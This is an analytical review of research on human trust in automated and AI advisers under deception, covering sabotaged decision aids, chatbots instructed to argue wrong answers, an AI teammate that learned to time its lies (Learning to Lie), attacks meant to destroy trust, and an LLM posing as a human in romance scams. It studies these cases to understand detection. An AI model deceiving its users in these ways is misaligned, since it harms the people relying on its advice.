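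Later work on AI advice gives some support to the idea that risk changes attitudes more than choices. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, review an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024) that compared advice from an AI system with advice from a human. When the risk was high, people's trust in the AI fell relative to their trust in the human, but according to Fike and colleagues, this shift was clearer in the trust people reported than in how much they relied on the advice.

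### Wrong advice from AI chatbots

Unlike a cockpit warning or a fault diagnosis, which consists of a few words, an AI chatbot can argue for its answer, respond to objections and sound sure of itself. This might help users notice its mistakes or persuade them that it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and gave a new answer to each. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about the same as guessing.

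In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some participants, right half the time for others, and always wrong for a third group, because the experimenters had instructed it to argue for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive in that case. Participants evidently couldn't tell from the arguments alone which kind of chatbot they had.

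Participants relied heavily on the chatbots at first, and less once they saw evidence of mistakes. New users may therefore need no persuading to follow a good chatbot, but they are also vulnerable to a bad one until they see its mistakes.

A good record can also make a later mistake more harmful. In the first experiment, the chatbot sometimes argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation after being right in the first four. The 24 participants whose chatbot did this moved about 46 points towards the wrong answer on the experiment's measure of confidence. Participants with the same chatbot moved about 45 points on average whether it was right or wrong, so the 24 showed no sign of resisting the false claim. However, the fifth question was the one they had been least sure of, which must have made them easier to persuade.

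In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and other people 65%. The researchers write of participants "trusting" the advisers, but these percentages measure how often the advisers persuaded them. The researchers asked about trust as an attitude in a survey at the end. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, so persuasion may not mean that participants had judged the adviser competent.

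Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult a chatbot while taking a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people towards an intuitive wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Participants consulted it on more than half of the trials.

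According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*, participants without the chatbot were right about 46% of the time. With the chatbot, they were right 71% of the time when its answer was correct and about 31% of the time when its answer was wrong. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning.

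These figures can also describe a sensible policy, although the name suggests a failure. If the rates stayed the same, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right on more than about 38% of questions. People who get fewer than half of the questions right on their own can benefit from an adviser that is often wrong. The increase in confidence is harder to defend, because it also came with wrong answers and would discourage people from checking.

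These experiments didn't let people answer "I don't know", and *surrender* may affect that choice too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. A doctor with AI advice might make a diagnosis when she would otherwise have ordered another test, and comparing her aided and unaided answers would then understate the harm.

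Shaw and Nave found that wrong advice still affected participants who were paid for each correct answer and told whether they had been right. This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues, whose participants needed feedback and used it well. The difference is probably in what participants could learn from the feedback. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, it was right to ignore a chatbot that had been wrong four times, so participants only had to adjust how far they followed it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right on some questions and wrong on others. Participants could learn from feedback that it made mistakes, but not whether its next answer would be wrong. In the inspection example, someone can use feedback to choose a better value of f, but feedback alone doesn't show her which verdicts to reject.

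Shaw and Nave also found that participants who trusted AI more showed more surrender, as did those who scored lower on fluid intelligence and on need for cognition, a person's tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. These are correlations, so trusting participants may have differed in other ways that made them follow the chatbot. If trust was the cause, it should have helped the same people when the chatbot was right. A study therefore has to test both right and wrong answers to avoid making trust look purely helpful or purely harmful.

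When an automated system makes a mistake, changes in people's trust don't reliably predict how their decisions will change. Of the six studies that Fike and colleagues review, only an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Their reported trust fell, but their reliance on the advice fell by less. Manzey and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Their students' trust recovered after a failure, but their checking remained thorough. The difference may be due to the task. The students had been trained to verify every diagnosis and could do so with a few clicks, so they could easily act on one bad experience for the rest of the session. People who become wary of an AI adviser but can't quickly check its answers may continue to accept them.

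## Does trust make operators miss tampered information?

A person who tampers with an aid can choose when it goes wrong, and can put the errors where they do the most harm or where the operator is least likely to look. Nobody chooses when accidental faults occur, so an operator who has learned how often a system fails by accident knows little about how it will behave after an attack.

### Why a reliable system can still deceive

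In the following invented example, a program gives an operator 100 recommendations about moving supplies. Ninety-five are routine, and following a wrong one costs 1 unit. The other five are critical, and following a wrong one costs 50. If the program makes random errors 5% of the time and she follows all its recommendations, her average loss is

0.05 × (95 × 1 + 5 × 50) = 17.25 units

If a saboteur falsifies only the five critical recommendations, the program is still right 95 times out of 100, but she loses 250 units, more than 14 times as much. If her trust matches the program's 95% reliability, it is well calibrated in both cases, but it doesn't protect her from the sabotage.

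She could check some of the recommendations before following them. The table gives her average loss if a check always reveals an error.

| What she checks | Random errors | Saboteur falsifies the critical five |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 250 |
| 20 recommendations at random | 14 | 200 |
| The five critical ones | 5 | 0 |

Checking the critical recommendations works best in both columns. A saboteur who knew her habits could falsify five routine recommendations, but she would lose only 5 units. But it is hard to know which recommendations are critical. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, imagines an enemy who alters the quantity of supplies on their way to a base, or the orders that send aircraft to a target. Such an altered entry may look routine.

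A saboteur can also choose when to tamper with a system. Manzey and colleagues had their aid give 18 correct diagnoses before the wrong one, and a saboteur could build trust in the same way by leaving the system alone until its operators depended on it.

The saboteur may also falsify the evidence that would expose the attack. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, replayed normal data to the plant's operators. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes this as an attack on the operators' trust in their control display. But even an operator who distrusted the display and checked it every minute would have seen normal readings. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a second navigation system that the loose cable didn't affect, but a saboteur may tamper with the second source too.

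Trust is therefore only part of the problem. If an operator checks a share c of the falsified items, and each check reveals the falsification with probability d, then

share detected = c × d

Trust mainly affects c, the share of falsified items that an operator checks. It may also lower d, the share of those checked items that the operator recognizes as false, since some students in Manzey and colleagues' study opened the right readings without taking them in. But d depends largely on the quality of the forgery and on whether the operator has an independent source. If d is 0.3, an operator who checks half of the falsified items detects 15% of them, and one who checks them all detects 30%. If d is close to zero, as it must have been for anyone who relied on the displays that Stuxnet had compromised, even complete distrust makes almost no difference.

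*Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI systems that advise people, includes a model with a similar implication. A person who trusts the AI system adopts any prediction that passes her assessment of its performance. A person who doesn't trust it verifies the prediction first, accepts it if it passes, and substitutes her own judgement only if it fails. Both therefore accept an attacker's false prediction if it passes. An attacker could concentrate on making a false output pass, for instance by attaching a plausible explanation to it, the method that *When AI Persuades* (2026) examines.

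### From trusting people to trusting data

The idea that trust makes people miss deception comes from research on personal relationships. In 1986, McCornack and Parks proposed that as two people grow closer, each becomes more confident that they can tell when the other is lying. In their account, this confidence makes people more inclined to assume that the other is telling the truth, and so worse at noticing lies. They called this inclination truth bias. *Electronic Deception* applies the same reasoning to messages sent by computer, and reports that knowing a person's normal behaviour and feeling close to them increase confidence, which indirectly makes people detect less deception.

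People are poor at detecting lies, even from strangers. In a meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo (2006) found that people correctly identify 61% of truths and 47% of lies on average. Counting correctly identified lies as hits gives a hit rate of 0.47, a false-alarm rate of 0.39 and a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 2.56 for the soldier detector in the earlier example. Truth bias affects only the response criterion, so removing it would make people catch more lies but also reject more truths.

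It is usually sensible to assume that information is true. If one record in a hundred is false, someone who believes all of them is right about 99% of them. A saboteur who tampers with records takes advantage of this assumption.

Biros (1998) extended truth bias from people to artifacts, his term for the information systems that people make and use. Autrey (2001), in *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection*, describes Biros's participants as "trusting and easily deceived". The idea overlaps with automation bias, but someone can show truth bias without having an aid that gives advice. A supply officer who believes a falsified stock figure and then makes her own plan shows truth bias, even though no machine has made the decision for her.

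Autrey explains that this matters for security because only the people who use a number are likely to notice if an intruder changes it. Firewalls and intrusion detection systems control who enters a network, and some also check that data arrive intact, but they don't check whether the content makes sense.

More direct evidence on trust comes from research on misinformation. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which false information influenced people's judgements more when they considered its source credible, and others in which scepticism and mistrust reduced its influence. These results support the idea that trust makes people miss falsehoods. However, most research in this field asks people whether statements or headlines are true, and what people believe can differ from what they do. In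 one study cited in the review, people deliberately shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false.

By contrast, Dziubinski (2003), in *Deception Detection in a Computer-Mediated Environment*, tested 119 military communications personnel on recognising deceptive messages and found no relationship between their trust and their accuracy. Participants were less accurate with audio and text than with richer media, which suggests that a number in a database would be even harder to judge. A sample of this size would almost certainly reveal a correlation of 0.4 but would probably miss one of 0.15.

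The two sets of results may be compatible. Suppose a trusting person identifies 40% of lies and 70% of truths, while a suspicious person identifies 60% of lies and 50% of truths. If half of the messages are lies, both are right 55% of the time, but the trusting person misses more lies. A study that scored truths and lies together would show no effect of trust on accuracy. The effect would still matter greatly to someone guarding a weapons system, because believing a false message and doubting a true one have very different consequences.

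### Warnings and training

If people believe data by default, a warning might make them check it more carefully. In *Inside the Fence*, Biros, George and Zmud (2005) describe a field experiment, first published in 2002, in which they tested several ways of alerting professionals to manipulated data. Traditional classroom training had no effect. Warnings that the data might be of poor quality helped people detect more of the manipulated data. Warnings combined with just-in-time training, given when people need it, also improved detection but produced more false alarms (sound data judged to be manipulated).

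Even the people who were best at detecting manipulated data found only 25% of it. In terms of the formula above, c × d was at most 0.25, but the results don't show whether people failed to check or checked and saw nothing wrong. People who detected more of the manipulation did their tasks more accurately but spent longer on each problem. Those who raised more false alarms were less accurate.

The false alarms matter because sound records far outnumber tampered ones in most databases. In an invented example, an intruder has altered 20 of 1,000 records. Before training, a clerk detects 15% of the altered records and wrongly questions 2% of the sound ones. After training, she detects 25% and wrongly questions 6%.

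| | Altered records detected | Sound records questioned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 of 20 | about 20 of 980 | 1.02 |
| After training | 5 of 20 | about 59 of 980 | 0.88 |

Training has made the operator more suspicious but no better at telling altered records from sound ones. It could still be worthwhile. If each missed alteration does 50 units of harm, the two extra detections prevent 100 units, which outweighs the 39 extra false alarms as long as each does less than about 2.6 units of harm. So neither the increase in false alarms that Biros and colleagues found nor a higher detection rate is enough on its own to show whether the training worked.

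The experiment varied warnings and training rather than trust. A warning about data quality probably lowers people's trust in the data, but they also learn from it what kind of problem to expect and that someone wants them to look for it. Any of these effects could make them check more.

Autrey tried to improve detection with training based on information manipulation theory, which comes from research on conversation. The theory holds that a speaker can deceive by saying something false, leaving something out, changing the subject or being deliberately unclear. Her participants completed one command-and-control simulation before the training and another after it. The results were inconclusive, and she suggests that training needs to be specific to the system and the subject matter.

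This seems right, because a false number in a table has none of the gestures, hesitations or evasive phrases that might expose a lying person. A supply officer can recognise a false fuel figure only if she knows roughly how much fuel a base uses or can compare the figure with another record, and general lessons about deception provide neither that knowledge nor a second record. Dziubinski found partial support for training, but her participants judged messages from people, which contain more of the clues that such training covers.

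The Air Force continued to fund research on deception, with Biros among the investigators. *Detecting Deception in the Military Infosphere* (Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues, 2007), the final report of one programme, concerns combining human detection with automated tools. Trained people still missed most of the manipulation in the field experiment, which is a good reason to give them such tools.

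### Does it matter who caused the failure?

The studies above tested whether people notice falsified information. An operator who learns that something is wrong with a system then has to decide how much to keep using it. That decision might depend on whether she thinks a broken part or an enemy caused the problem.

A group at the State University of New York at Buffalo studied this problem for the Air Force in the late 1990s. They called it aided adversarial decision making, meaning decisions that military staff make with computer aids that an enemy may have corrupted. According to Daly, the work had three phases. The group first reviewed earlier research and proposed a model of how operators judge a system. They then designed a framework for experiments and produced the Jian checklist, and finally ran an experiment.

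Their model adapts the lens model from psychology, in which a person uses cues she can observe to judge something she can't. An operator can't observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so she infers it from cues such as its predictability and past reliability. Her trust is well calibrated if she gives each cue about as much weight as it deserves. In this model, deception interferes with calibration by breaking the connection between a cue and trustworthiness. If a saboteur keeps a corrupted system's behaviour predictable, for example, an operator who relies on predictability will misjudge the system, even though her way of judging worked well before.

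In *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000), Bisantz and Seong compared how people responded to a decision aid's failures when they were told the cause was sabotage, told it was an ordinary hardware or software failure, or given no cause. The third condition provides a baseline. Without it, a difference between the other two could mean either that sabotage lowers trust or that an innocent explanation raises it.

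Operators have good reasons to react differently to sabotage than to an ordinary fault. In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators' distrust of one component didn't spread to independent ones. This makes sense after an ordinary fault, since a broken pump is not evidence that a separate heater is faulty. After sabotage, an operator has reason to doubt everything the intruder could have reached. She also can't assume that the next failure will resemble the last one, because the intruder may have changed plans.

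Bisantz and Seong report only "some support" for the factors in their framework. Daly is also cautious, writing that different causes may affect people's trust in a system and their use of it. He adds that the group took people's selection of information to imply trust, which again raises the problem of inferring an attitude from behaviour.

In another Air Force thesis, Fields (2001) had people carry out a simulated command-and-control task in which they could contact an outside source to verify suspicious information. According to Daly, participants who perceived an attack behaved no less trustingly than the others. Some said they had been too busy to contact the source, and others had forgotten that they could. This suggested to Daly that suspicion might change behaviour only when people have time to act on it.

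### An air-defence task under suspicion

Daly tested this idea with 40 participants, all either officers studying at the Air Force Institute of Technology or cadets from a nearby university. They used a training simulator for weapons directors, the crew members on a radar aircraft who direct fighters against enemy planes. The simulator recommended which aircraft to send against which threat. Participants could accept a single recommendation with one click, or all the current ones from a menu. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks, plus positioning it with the mouse.

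Participants practised for two 15-minute sessions, with the recommendations available only in the second, and then filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the recommendations. Daly had also shown them a slide stating that inexperienced weapons directors who used the recommendations scored as well as experienced ones. Next they read a briefing that placed them near Malta, defending it against extremists who had seized the neighbouring island of Gozo.

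Half of the participants read that all systems were working. The other half read that an enemy had attacked the software behind the recommendations. They also read that tests showed the recommendations to be about 15% less effective and reliable, but that the display still seemed to work correctly. Daly also varied task load by giving half of each group about 2.5 times as many aircraft. After the task, participants filled in the trust questionnaire again, using a scale from 1 to 6 on which 3 meant "disagree" and 4 meant "agree".

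| Group (ten people each) | Trust before | Trust after | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, low load | 4.99 | 4.72 | 82% |
| No attack, high load | 5.00 | 4.90 | 84% |
| Reported attack, low load | 5.29 | 3.54 | 42% |
| Reported attack, high load | 4.93 | 3.38 | 62% |

After the task, trust averaged about 4.8 among participants who had not read about an attack and 3.5 among those who had. Reading about the attack also sharply reduced use of the recommendations, but much less when participants were busy. The two groups that read about it trusted the recommendations about equally, but the busier group accepted 20 percentage points more of them, so something other than trust must explain the difference. Daly suggests that participants under high load lost track of the situation and fell back on the faster method to keep some control.

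That explanation is plausible, but he didn't measure situation awareness. A participant who knew exactly what was happening might have done the same, because directing every aircraft by hand would have let some attackers through, and a recommendation that is 15% less reliable can still be better than no response.

Daly concludes that task load changes the relationship between trust and use, because load made a significant difference among participants who had read about the attack but not among the others. This doesn't establish that the effect of load differed between the two. A direct test, using the averages and variation he reports, gives F(1, 36) = 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.055, which rises to about 0.11 without one participant who accepted no recommendations. Participants who hadn't read about the attack also had little room to increase their use, since they already accepted more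 than four-fifths of the recommendations. It is safer to conclude that people who suspect a system use it more when they are busy.

The experiment also comes close to isolating the effect of trust, because everyone used the same software and only the briefing differed. Across both levels of load, the reported attack lowered trust by 1.35 points and use by 31 percentage points. Use therefore fell by about 23 percentage points for each point of trust lost, or 34 under low load and 15 under high load. These figures probably overstate the effect of trust, because the briefing also gave participants a reason to accept fewer recommendations whatever their attitude to the system.

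### Trust and use within the groups

Across all 40 participants, Daly found a correlation of 0.68 between trust and use, far above the average of 0.15 in Patton's review. But his briefing had lowered both trust and use in half of the participants, and combining the groups produces a correlation from that difference alone. Even if trust and use had been unrelated within every group, the correlation across all 40 would still have been about 0.49.

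The correlation within each group can be calculated from the individual results in an appendix to the thesis. Under low load, it was 0.67 both with and without the reported attack. Under high load, it was 0.43 with the attack and −0.21 without it. Each group had only ten participants, so none of these figures means much alone. In the low-load group that read about the attack, for instance, leaving out the participant who accepted nothing reduces the correlation from 0.67 to 0.48. Combining the four groups after removing the differences between their averages gives a correlation of 0.45 (95% confidence interval about 0.15 to 0.67).

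A correlation of 0.45 is still fairly strong, but participants rated their trust after the task. Three of the seven statements about trust concerned whether they had been willing to accept recommendations in risky, safe or uncertain situations. Someone who had just accepted nearly all the recommendations would naturally agree with these statements. To some extent, then, participants were reporting their own behaviour, and the correlation shows that they did so fairly accurately.

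The ratings from before the task don't have this problem. Within the groups, their correlation with use was only 0.09. Their weakness is that half of the participants then read a briefing that changed their trust. The correlation was 0.30 among the 20 who read that all was well and −0.12 among the 20 who read about the attack, but neither differs significantly from zero. These data provide no evidence that a commander could have used the first questionnaire to predict who would keep using the system after news of an attack.

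### Suspicion without detection

Daly had wanted to alter information while participants were using the simulator, but his computers weren't powerful enough to run it in the necessary mode, so no recommendation was false. The experiment therefore measured how much people depend on a system they suspect, and it can't show whether they would recognise a falsified recommendation. Participants who accepted every recommendation missed no deception, and any who rejected one because of the reported attack had in effect raised a false alarm.

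*The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection* (Biros, Daly and Gunsch, 2004) seems to report the same experiment. Later researchers cite it for the finding that people rely more on automation when their workload is higher, which agrees with the thesis. The title refers to deception detection, but the experiment had no falsified recommendations. The only false information participants received was the report of the attack, and judging by their ratings and behaviour, most of them believed it.

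To test whether trust makes operators miss tampering, an experimenter would have to vary trust, then secretly falsify some of the information and count both the falsified items that participants accepted and the sound ones they rejected. Biros, George and Zmud used manipulated data but varied warnings rather than trust, and Daly varied trust but did not manipulate any information, so each experiment provides about half of this design. Adding a group whose system made the same errors by accident would show whether people miss deception more often than ordinary faults.

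Daly also suggests that an attacker could use his results by making enemy operators believe their system has been attacked, whether or not it has, which would lower their trust in it and slow their decisions. Speed matters because military planners often describe decisions as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and try to complete it faster than the enemy does.

Suppose the operator in the supply example hears a false rumour of sabotage, ignores all 100 recommendations and makes the decisions herself. If she gets 80% of both the routine and the critical ones right, her average loss is 69 units, compared with 17 if she had continued to trust the program. If the rumour were true and the saboteur had falsified the five critical recommendations, the same distrust would save her 181 units. Ignoring the program is therefore worthwhile on average only if she thinks the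 chance of such an attack is more than about 22%.

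## What changes when the automation itself deceives or is meant to detect deception?

Someone who falsifies a supply program's recommendations usually has to decide in advance which ones to falsify. An AI adviser can decide case by case, and if it tracks how its users have responded, it can give false answers when they are likely to be believed. Other AI systems, such as programs that flag fraudulent emails, are meant to detect deception. How much users trust such a system affects which lies they miss and which honest people they accuse.

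### An AI teammate that learned when to lie

In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 75 university students played a trivia game in teams of three students and an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the students chose a difficulty level and answered a question separately. Then they saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question in a chat, and each divided "influence points" among the three students and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to members who were right. The students learned the correct answer after every round.

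Suppose three players have 100 points each, and each gives 40 to the assistant and 20 to every player, including themselves. If the assistant and one player are right, the team scores 180 out of 300. If the assistant gives a false answer instead, the team scores 60. The players were supposed to allocate points according to their trust in each other's answers, but the points measure dependence rather than trust.

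For the first ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it chose in each round between a correct and a false answer, with the aim of lowering the team's score. A false answer costs the team points at once, but it also costs the assistant influence in later rounds. To weigh one against the other, the assistant used a model of how players would respond. One version of the model came from psychological research on trust. In simplified form, a player's expected trust after n<sub>s</sub> correct and n<sub>f</sub> wrong answers is

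expected trust = (1 + w<sub>s</sub>n<sub>s</sub>) / (2 + w<sub>s</sub>n<sub>s</sub> + w<sub>f</sub>n<sub>f</sub>)

where w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>f</sub> are the weights the player gives to successes and failures. With eight correct answers, two wrong ones and both weights equal to 1, expected trust is 0.75, and one more wrong answer lowers it to 0.69. If failures count three times as much, it starts at 0.56 and falls to 0.47. An assistant facing players of the second kind has more reason to save its false answers for rounds where they do the most damage.

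The other version was a neural network trained on data from the game, which predicted how points would be allocated based partly on each member's record over the last five rounds. With either model, the assistant compared the likely results of true and false answers several rounds ahead. When it gave a false answer, it copied the answer of the most accurate player so far, provided that player was wrong in that round, which made the false answer look like confirmation from a second source.

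Teams scored less per round during the attack than before it. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams that faced the neural network (p < 0.01) but not for the 12 that faced the psychological model (p = 0.12). There was no group without an attack, so the players might have got tired or picked harder questions, though this seems unlikely because the mix of difficulty levels hardly changed. A more serious problem is that any assistant that became less accurate would have lowered the scores. To show that the timing of the false answers mattered, the researchers would have needed an assistant that made as many errors at random.

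Players gave fewer and fewer points to the answers chosen by the neural-network assistant as the attack went on. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people do learn to distrust such an assistant, but only after it has done significant harm. The experiment did not measure whether any players suspected deliberate deception. They saw the correct answer after each round, so they had good reason to take points away from any assistant that kept getting questions wrong.

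The researchers also had language models divide the points, using the records of the human games. They warned the models in the instructions that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose, but the attack still significantly lowered every model's score. This result may not apply to people, but it suggests that knowing a deceiver may be present is little help in finding the false answers.

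### Attacks meant to destroy trust

Some attackers instead want people to stop using an aid that works. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, studied this with 225 online workers who identified birds in photographs with help from an AI model. The workers chose among nine kinds of bird, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own. The model was normally 96% accurate, but the researchers added visual noise to five of the first 16 photographs to make it misidentify the bird.

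For some workers, the researchers attacked five photographs chosen at random. For others, they attacked the five that people were most likely to feel confident about, which they predicted from how much 179 other people had agreed about such photographs. The next ten photographs had no added noise, and the model was right about all of them. On these, workers who had seen the model fail on easy photographs agreed with it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). They also reported somewhat less trust (p = 0.07).

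A user who is sure she is looking at a gull can tell that the model is wrong when it answers "sparrow", but she won't notice the same error if she has no idea what the bird is. An attacker who wants to keep her trust should therefore falsify answers she can't judge, while one who wants to destroy it should falsify answers she can judge.

The effect was small: the choice of photographs explained about 2% of the variation in agreement. Every group saw attacks, so the experiment compares two ways of attacking and can't show how much an attack reduces trust relative to no attack. As in the trivia game, the results show that people lost trust, not that they detected the deception. A worker who had recognised the tampering might have concluded that the model was good and that someone was altering the photographs. The model was always right on the last ten photographs, so workers who agreed with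 it less there were rejecting correct advice, which is disuse.

Attacks that depend on trust also tend to reduce it. *Position* describes a loop in which errors make people trust an AI system less, and once they stop using it, its false outputs can no longer mislead them. In its simulation of attacks timed to a user's trust, more frequent attacks weren't always more effective. The simulation had no human participants, so its results depend on how well its formulas describe people.

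### Why lost trust is not detection

A player who gives an assistant fewer points after a run of wrong answers may have realised that it is misleading her, or she may just think it is bad at trivia. The number of errors is often not enough to tell which.

Suppose an operator thinks a program is nine times as likely to have an ordinary fault as to have been sabotaged. A faulty program would get a random four of its next eight answers wrong, while a sabotaged one would get the four most important answers wrong. If she learns only that four answers were wrong, she should depend on the program less, but a fault is still nine times as likely as sabotage. If she also learns that those four were the most important answers, sabotage becomes nearly eight times as likely as a fault (70 to 9), because there are 70 ways to pick four answers out of eight and a random fault would produce this pattern only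 one time in 70.

Bad outcomes are therefore enough to lower trust, but an operator needs some further clue to detect deception, such as where the errors fall or who benefits from them. If the program had a fault, a run of correct answers is a reason for her to trust it again. But someone using the program to deceive her may be supplying correct answers to regain her trust before the next false one.

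Jones and colleagues come closest to testing whether people make this distinction. In their first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers afterwards asked them how often the chatbot had been wrong, how likely it was that its errors were accidental, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

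| Chatbot in the first four conversations | How often it was wrong | Errors were accidental | Someone instructed it to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right half the time | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Participants noticed how often the chatbot was wrong. They considered deceit and honest error about equally likely, even though the chatbot that was always wrong had been following instructions, but they suspected deceit more as the number of errors rose. The ratings probably overstate how many participants had thought of deceit during the conversations, because the consent form had mentioned that the study involved some deception and the question itself suggested the idea.

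Knowing the chatbot's record only partly protected participants. When the always-wrong chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the fifth, on a question where they had little confidence in their own answer, it persuaded 61%.

The chatbot's arguments contributed to this. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the conversations with a one-line hint that gave only the adviser's answer, and the conversations were much more persuasive than the hints. Across the experiments, true answers were easier to argue for than false ones only when participants were already very confident. So an explanation can make a false answer more convincing without helping most users see that it is false.

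Some users notice an error and go along with it anyway. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a study in which participants used a chatbot for five cybersecurity tasks, such as setting up a password or a firewall. They thought the study was about the chatbot's usefulness. After three tasks, the researchers secretly replaced it with a chatbot trained to give incorrect advice. The title appears to quote a participant who recognised bad advice but followed it. Users can recognise that advice is wrong without realising that someone intended it to be wrong.

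In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants exchanged messages with two partners for seven days without noticing that one was a language model posing as a person. They trusted the model more than the human partner. Once the researchers told them that one partner was a language model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it.

The clues were evidently there, but choosing the more machine-like of two partners is much easier than suspecting one without being prompted. Getting 20 out of 22 such choices right implies a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. Someone with the same sensitivity who mistook only one human in 100 for a machine, because she was reluctant to suspect people, would recognise only about a third of the machines. Truth bias could therefore keep people from noticing a deception they are able to detect.

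Trust also changes once people learn how they were deceived. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that exposes the manipulative tactics in a language model's advice. After the debriefing, participants who had the interface rated their intention to rely on the advice at 2.81 on average, compared with 3.63 in the control group. Their average rating of whether AI has users' best interests at heart also fell, from 4.61 to 4.18, while the control group's hardly changed. In Lee and See's terms, this was a loss of trust in the system's purpose, whereas a run of wrong answers mainly damages trust in its performance. These ratings measure reactions to a disclosure, so they don't show whether participants would have noticed the manipulation themselves.

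### How rarely research on attacks includes the user

Experiments like these make up a tiny part of research on attacks against AI. *Position* started from a public list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make an AI model fail, published from 2021 to 2025. A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "human", "trust" and "decision-making" left 5,719 papers. A program then kept those whose abstracts were similar enough to descriptions of six topics involving people. The researchers checked these by hand and found that nine, about 0.1% of the original list, dealt meaningfully with such a topic. Four of the nine concerned trust in AI, and none concerned the effect on people's decisions.

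The true share is probably somewhat higher. The search could miss relevant papers whose abstracts used unusual wording, and the list covers only one kind of attack from one branch of computer science, so it would leave out human factors research such as Bisantz and Seong's comparison of sabotage with ordinary failures. But even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, all the relevant papers together would still make up only about 1% of the list.

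### Phishing detectors

A phishing email imitates a trustworthy sender to obtain passwords or other sensitive information. Programs that label suspicious emails sometimes pass a phishing email as safe and sometimes flag a genuine one, which amounts to falsely accusing its sender.

Chen, Proctor and Li (2016), in *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, set out to compare two ways users can learn how reliable a phishing filter is: reading a description of its reliability, or learning from experience through feedback on their choices. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in two experiments, reported in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. Feedback brought both reported trust and behavior closer in line with the filter's reliability, while a description affected only reported trust. A company that only tells its staff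 how accurate the filter is may therefore change their opinion of it without changing how they respond to its warnings.

The kind of error a detector makes also affects how often people agree with it. Chen, Mishler and Hu (2018), in *Conveying automation reliability and automation error type*, had 510 people classify 20 emails as phishing or legitimate with the help of a detector that was 60% or 90% reliable. Its errors were either all false alarms or all misses. People agreed less with the detector when its errors were false alarms. When the 60% detector's errors were misses, they agreed with it more than they should have, though feedback reduced this.

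The detector with 60% accuracy gets eight of the 20 emails wrong. If half of the emails are phishing, a version whose only errors are misses will pass eight of the ten phishing emails as safe, and a user who trusts it completely will accept all eight. A version whose only errors are false alarms will catch every phishing email but also flag eight of the ten genuine ones. Both versions have the same accuracy, so a user who knows only the accuracy can't tell which mistake to look out for.

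Chen and colleagues recommend that an unreliable detector err toward false alarms rather than misses, but Wickens and colleagues found that false alarms generally do more damage. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the phishing task had the email in front of them, so they could quickly check a false alarm. In an office where most warnings are false, people may eventually stop checking.

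A warning's content also affects the two errors differently. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) reports an experiment with 750 people that compared warnings written by experts with warnings written by language models. Some explanations pointed out the email's suspicious features. Others were counterfactual, describing what would have to be different for the program to reach another verdict. Pointing out features worked better against real phishing, but counterfactual explanations reduced false positives. A designer may therefore have to decide which error matters more.

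### Lie detectors and false accusations

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most clearly shows how a detection aid affects accusations. The researchers asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the false one. They used the statements to train an algorithm that classifies a text as true or false. Then 2,040 other people, the judges, each read one statement and decided whether it was a lie. Judges earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half of the statements were lies, and that calling one a lie could cost its writer a bonus.

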